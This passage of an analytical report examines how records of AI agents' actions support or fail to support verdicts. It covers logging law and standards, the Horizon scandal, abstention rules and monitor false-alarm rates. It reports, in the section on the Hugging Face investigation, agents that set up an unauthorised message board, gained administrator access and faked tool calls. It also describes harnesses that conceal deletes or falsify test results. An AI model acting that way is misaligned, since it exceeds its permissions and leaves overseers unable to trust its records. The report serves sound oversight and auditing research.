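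Keeping a second record exposes more data, so Zhao et al. would limit it to the fields needed for the verdict. Even a random task reference lets companies link a person's activity across services. Luitel therefore wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

### Laws and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, postponed them. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use,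 so the rule probably won't cover many agents that clean up databases or write code. Zhao et al. point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

Two technical standards are meant to add some detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that reached final draft in August 2026, describes common logging capabilities and a shared information model for logs. It is designed for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft prEN 18229-1, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to the international standard and is intended to support the AI Act. It covers storage, retention, log protection and privacy, and sets requirements for deciding which events to log. It was still awaiting approval in late September 2026. Because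 providers choose the events based on their own risks, two systems could both comply and still keep logs that can't be matched to each other. None of the European draft's section headings mentions an independent record.

The IETF draft is more concrete about agents and lists fields that every audit event must contain, but as a draft it creates no legal duty. The IETF's working group on the identity of programs adopted the text in September 2026 under the title *AI Identity Management System*, replacing Kasselman and colleagues' version. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that lists what developers should log. The table compares the two lists with the fields above.

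| Field | IETF draft, minimum | Singapore companion report |
|---|---|---|
| Operation identifier | Yes | Not listed |
| Sequence number | Not listed | Not listed |
| Arguments | Only the action requested and the resource | Yes |
| Result | Not listed | Yes |
| Acting identity | Agent, and the user or system behind it | Under a separate principle |
| Authorization | The decision | Not listed |
| Versions | Not listed | Not listed |

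The lists complement each other. A record that met only the IETF minimum would show that a particular agent had permission to run a delete on the production database, but not which rows it selected or whether the command succeeded. One that followed only the Singapore list would contain the command and its outcome, but nothing to link them to the server's entry. The IETF draft leaves the policy format, the criteria for compliance and the retention period to each organization. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for keeping several agents' records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents, but don't specify how to do it.

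The Singapore list also includes the agent's reasoning, such as plans it rejected. A fixed program can accurately record what the model wrote, but not whether the written reasons were the real ones.

A separate IETF draft addresses linking records by having each participant write its own and pass identifying context along with its requests. An independent third party can optionally keep a log. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Google's payment protocol for agents can show which limits a user approved, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep that evidence.

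### The Horizon ledger

When courts trust an automatic record, people can be wrongly imprisoned, as happened with the UK Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon, built by Fujitsu, kept branch accounts from 1999. When a branch's cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. Many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft and false accounting.

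In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that its original version was not remotely robust. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

Horizon had much of what deterministic record-keeping requires. Fixed code wrote the entries, and each had a time, an amount and a user. But it lacked an operation identifier that the system would accept only once. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a sub-postmaster moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to its smaller outreach branch, and the screen froze while she was recording its arrival. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Such an identifier would have prevented this. A reliable identity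 field would also have helped, because some of the entries that Fujitsu inserted could look like a sub-postmaster's own.

Other faults could produce a wrong balance even when every field was filled in. These faults can be found only by comparing the ledger with something outside it, and the cash in the till was always available for that. A mismatch could mean either that someone had taken money or that the ledger was wrong. Nobody could tell which without further evidence, so the next step should have been to look for a third record. At Dalmellington, a count of the cash left in the main branch could have shown that only £8,000 had gone out.

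By contrast, since a reform took effect in 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until then, prosecutors had to show that it was working properly before they could use its records. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice described the presumption as the current rule in England and Wales and asked whether to change it. The presumption still applied when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform, after the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its report in July 2025.

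The presumption is practical because most computers work most of the time, and proving this in every trial would be slow. But a defendant can rebut it only with evidence that the other side usually holds. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to get system logs and error reports. An engineer accused on the basis of a vendor's harness log could have the same trouble getting the records needed to challenge it.

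EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* says the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. This distinction makes sense for a photograph, but an agent's log could fit either category. A harness appears only to record what the model and the tools produced, but its code determines which replies to keep, how to shorten them and what to call the database. If courts treated such a log as a mere recording, they would presume it was reliable even when, like SWE-agent's, it left out calls the model had made.

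## Deciding, abstaining and whether better records must come first

What happened may still be unclear after a monitor has weighed all the available records. The monitor can then answer yes, answer no, or *abstain*, which means leaving the question open and requesting more evidence. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this choice in 1970.

### Chow's rule

Let *A* be the cost of abstaining, such as the work of obtaining another record, and *E* the cost of a wrong answer. If the more probable answer is right with probability *p*, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. The monitor should give that answer only if this cost is no higher than *A*, which means

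*p* ≥ 1 − *A*/*E*

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 20 for an error, the monitor should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 0.95. In the earlier example of three conflicting reports, the probability of yes was 0.55. Answering yes would carry an expected penalty of 0.45 × 20 = 9, so the monitor should ask for another record. That record needs to come from a sufficiently reliable source. If a fourth independent source is right 90% of the time and reports yes, the probability of yes rises only to 0.92. A source that is right 98% of the time would raise the probability of whichever answer it gave above 0.95.

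*A* can differ from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Requesting a gateway log takes little effort on the day of the incident but much more once only an archived copy remains. If no further record exists, *A* is the loss from leaving the question open, for example by keeping an agent suspended.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. Small changes to the assumptions lowered the answer from 0.55 to 0.38, but neither figure is close to 0.95, so the advice stays the same.

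Wrongly blaming an agent and wrongly clearing it rarely do equal harm. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives a separate threshold for each error. If *p* is the probability that the agent is responsible and *A* is the loss from abstaining, the monitor should blame the agent when *p* is at least 1 − *A*/(loss from wrongly blaming) and clear it when *p* is at most *A*/(loss from wrongly clearing).

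In the database example, the probability that the agent deleted the production rows was about 2.3%, assuming a 20% chance that the harness would conceal such a delete. If wrongly clearing the agent is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the company can clear it when the probability of deletion is 5% or lower. That limit would be met even if the chance of concealment were as high as 46%. If wrongly clearing the agent is 100 times as bad, the limit falls to 1%, and the company would need good reason to put the chance of concealment below about 7% before clearing it.

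### A shared memory that can keep both answers

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, published in November 2026, builds abstention into a program called CRT. CRT manages a memory that several agents share, and it uses fixed code without a language model. When an agent writes a value that contradicts the stored one, CRT scores both claims from 0 to 1. The score is the average of three numbers:

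- Recency starts at 1 and, by default, halves every 24 hours.
- Evidence depends on the type of support and its relevance. A database record counts for up to 0.90, tool output for 0.85 and an agent's unsupported claim for 0.30.
- Trust is the share of the source's earlier claims on the same subject that turned out to be correct. New sources start at 0.5.

CRT ignores how confident an agent says it is. If the two scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps both claims.

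Suppose two new sources disagree. One made an unsupported claim just now, which scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. The other supplied a database record 24 hours ago, which scores (0.5 + 0.90 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63. These scores are nearly tied under CRT, although most investigators would probably prefer the database record.

The researchers compared CRT with a memory that always accepts the latest write, using Twitter rumours, questions with conflicting web sources, and invented agent memories. Each pair of figures in the table lists CRT first and the latest-write memory second. The last column counts decisions in which the correct value was available but the program chose another.

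| Test | Cases decided | Decisions that were correct | Correct value rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,950 rumours | 74% / 100% | 17.7% / 16.0% | Not measurable |
| 495 questions | 21% / 89% | 42.2% / 38.4% | 3.9% / 12.2% |
| 3,456 invented memory items | 58% / 97% | 69.2% / 58.8% | 12.7% / 23.3% |

CRT rejected correct values significantly less often in both tests that measured this. Its gain in accuracy was significant only on the invented memories.

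The benefit is limited under Chow's rule. On the invented memories, 31% of CRT's decisions were wrong. If an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, a program that always abstained would do better. An error must be between about 1.8 and 3.2 times as bad as abstaining for CRT to beat both that program and one that accepts the latest write. The 0.05 gap between scores is not a probability, so it doesn't adjust to how bad an error is. The researchers suggest fitting the gap and the weights to how bad errors and abstentions are, but have not done so.

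Abstaining also favours the older claim, because CRT leaves the stored value active and files the new one as pending. An agent that reads only active values won't notice the dispute. When the researchers replayed the same writes one at a time, CRT always produced the same result. When the writes arrived simultaneously, it reproduced the result in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. CRT lost no claims, but which claim it made active varied.

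### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be wrong even if it rarely flags a clean record. In the *Hearsay* tests, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. At those rates, if a company had 10,000 records and 1% were altered, the monitor would flag 49 of the 100 altered records and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 49 of its 544 alarms, or 9%, would be right.

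The table applies the same calculation to all the readers that Dai and colleagues tested.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Correct alarms if 1% are altered | Correct alarms if 10% are altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9% | 52% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2% | 18% |

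Suppose 1% of records are altered and a reader catches 49% of the alterations. For 95% of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about one in 3,800 clean records.

Dai and colleagues' comparison program looks much better, since it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or changed text in 84 clean records. But 84 records are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, the chance of seeing none in 84 records would be about 5% (0.964⁸⁴). The 3.6% figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of trials (3/84).

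If 1% of records were altered, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that only about one in five of the program's alarms was right. To show that at least 95% would be right, the company would need to run the program on about 5,800 clean records without a false alarm. That number assumes the records are independent, but the 84 came from only fourteen tasks. The program's alarms are easier to check than a model's general warning, because each one points to a passage that differs from the ledger.

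### Whether the records answer the question

A company may have extensive logs and still lack the fact it needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how well simple rules detect whether records are enough to establish facts such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Its 64 artificial cases combine eight kinds of record, such as provenance graphs and signed permissions, with eight conditions. In one condition the evidence is complete. In the other seven, a program removes something, such as the policy or the chain of approvals, or inserts conflicting identities.

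| Rule for calling the records sufficient | Cases it called sufficient | Cases it called sufficient wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 |
| A record has a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger or signed entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four standard documents all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a validator for its type | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer, which checks each required fact | 8 | 0 |

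The first two rules wrongly accepted the records in 75% of all cases, and the third in 50%. Eight of the 64 cases (12.5%) had sufficient records. So did 14% of the cases with a trace, which means a trace was almost no evidence that the records were sufficient.

This result partly follows from the design, because a rule that only checks whether a trace exists can't detect that an approval is missing from it. Solozobov also generated the correct answers with fixed rules that no independent person checked, and the artificial cases don't show how often real records have these gaps. The scorer that checks each fact never accepted insufficient records, but it classified only 56% of the facts correctly, and 25% when the records contained conflicting identities. It could detect that something was wrong but often couldn't identify the problem, which limits its use for deciding which record to obtain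 next.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which describes the method behind the scorer, makes the related criticism that current monitoring software can reconstruct which tools an agent called but doesn't check whether the records establish who had authority for a particular decision.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Jeroen Janssen sets out what a record must contain to answer such questions. The *evidentiary-adequacy criterion* covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a permission was valid when an agent used it. A record can answer one only if it contains both of the following:

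- *Typing* assigns the events to the relevant legal categories, for example by marking a file as protected data.
- A *relation* connects them in the way the question requires, for example by showing that a message came from that file or that a permission was still valid at the time.

Suppose one agent may read confidential documents about a merger and another may send messages to a trading desk, but using the documents in a message is forbidden. A log can't show a breach unless it both links a message to a file and marks that file as confidential.

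Janssen argues for the criterion by working through four such questions. The criterion is a minimum requirement, because a record can contain both elements and still be false. It also allows some information to be added later. For example, if a list of confidential files survives from the day of the message, an auditor can use it to supply the missing type, but the link between a file and a message is usually much harder to reconstruct.

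Janssen plans to test the criterion with three panels of experts. The first would receive only an action log, the second a log with provenance, and the third a log with provenance and legal types. If the first panel answered questions about relations as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen had no results when the report appeared in July 2026. Zhao et al. propose, but have not run, a similar test of their own method. Researchers would start from complete records with known violations, delete parts of the records, and count both wrong verdicts and correct "undecidable" ones.

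### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can remain uncertain even with a huge number of records. The investigators were two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had two main sources:

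- a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, containing more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They also compared the two sources by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

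Some questions remained open. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, but agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by July 19. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while another ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that more careful fakes might leave no sign in a transcript. They also could not explain why many runs had ended at the same time on July 12.

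The investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although other instances of that model had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it. A more reliable reader would have made fewer mistakes, but it could not have recovered a command that the transcript had replaced with a fake one unless the command left traces elsewhere.

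### The argument that records must come first

This suggests a general argument about priorities:

1. A sound verdict needs records that would have been different if the answer were different.
2. Many records of agents' actions would have been the same.
3. A better reader cannot supply what nobody recorded.

If all three premises hold, a company that wants reliable verdicts should improve its records before it improves its monitors.

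Zhao et al. proved the first premise for verdicts that must never be wrong. Whether the second holds depends on the question being asked. None of the frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check for omissions. But the readers in that study could usually name the fault in the code, and few of the unaltered records were misleading. The records were good enough to answer many questions about the work, but not to show that nothing was missing.

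The third premise is true by definition, but it doesn't show that missing evidence is a company's main problem. Some monitors ignore a source's track record even when it is in the prompt, and judges often miss faults that are visible in a trace. In those cases, the company needs a better monitor or judge. A company can test for this by giving its monitor cases in which the records contain the answer. If the monitor fails on these, more logs are unlikely to help much.

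### Background knowledge

One objection to the first premise is that a capable monitor can use information that isn't in the records. For example, it may rule out a company's clean-up script as the cause of a Wednesday deletion because the script runs only on Sundays. That reasoning is sound if the schedule was in force that week, but it relies on another record, the schedule, which someone should check.

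Background knowledge can also supply the prior odds. If the records are equally probable whether or not the agent deleted the rows, they leave those odds unchanged. The monitor may still decide under Chow's rule if the prior probability is already above the threshold. Suppose agents delete production rows in 1% of runs. A monitor that clears every agent is right 99% of the time without reading any records, but it never catches a deletion. The objection therefore shows that a monitor can be right on average without informative records, but it doesn't help a company find out whether a particular agent was responsible.

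### Asking questions while the agent is running

A monitor that reads finished logs is limited to what they contain, but one that works during the run can collect new evidence. It could pause a delete, count the rows in staging and production, and find out who is signed in to the shared account. In the database example, these checks might have settled the question that the four records leave open.

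The monitor needs its own connection to the database for this. If it queries the database through the harness, a faulty harness can return a false result, as in the experiment where a harness replaced failed test results before they reached the model. The monitor also has to run the query before the evidence disappears and store the result where others can check it.

*Janus* (2026) describes a system that records evidence before an action takes effect. If a program acts first and logs afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves the action unrecorded, and a malicious instruction that takes over the program can corrupt what it logs. The system therefore places a gate in front of the action. When someone outside the agent approves or refuses a proposal, the log links the answer to that exact proposal, so the agent can't reuse it for another.

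A monitor can also test the logs. It could delete 300 dummy rows, one at a time, and check that the harness log shows every delete. If none is missing, the rule of three puts the log's loss rate for such deletes below 1%. This result is only weak evidence against deliberate concealment, because a harness that recognizes the test deletes could log them all and still omit a real one.

Being able to ask live questions weakens the case for improving records before monitors, because a capable monitor can help create the records it needs. The monitor still needs a source for this extra evidence, so a company that replaced its monitor's database access with a better model would lose this advantage.

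### Choosing which cases to check

A monitor's alarms can be useful without being certain if people use them only to decide which records to check first. In 10,000 records, 91% of Claude's 544 alarms would be false, but the rest would catch 49 of the 100 altered records. Someone who checked 544 records at random would expect to find about five of them.

Chow's comparison of costs applies here too. Checking the flagged records is worthwhile if missing an alteration would cost more than about 11 times as much as checking a record. Checking the unflagged records as well is worthwhile only if a miss would cost more than about 185 times as much. Between those figures, the alarms save a lot of work, and the company can start using them before it improves its logs. But the people who check the flagged records still need something to compare them with, and the monitor would miss the other 51 alterations.

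The argument for improving records first is strong for final verdicts about a particular agent, especially when someone may have left out an entry. But it gives companies little reason to delay monitoring, because they can pause agents and select cases for review on much less evidence.

A later reader may mistake such provisional decisions for findings. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) would require the record of a decision based on an unsettled claim to state what it does not establish. In the database example, the company could record that it suspended the agent because production rows were missing and that it had not established who deleted them.
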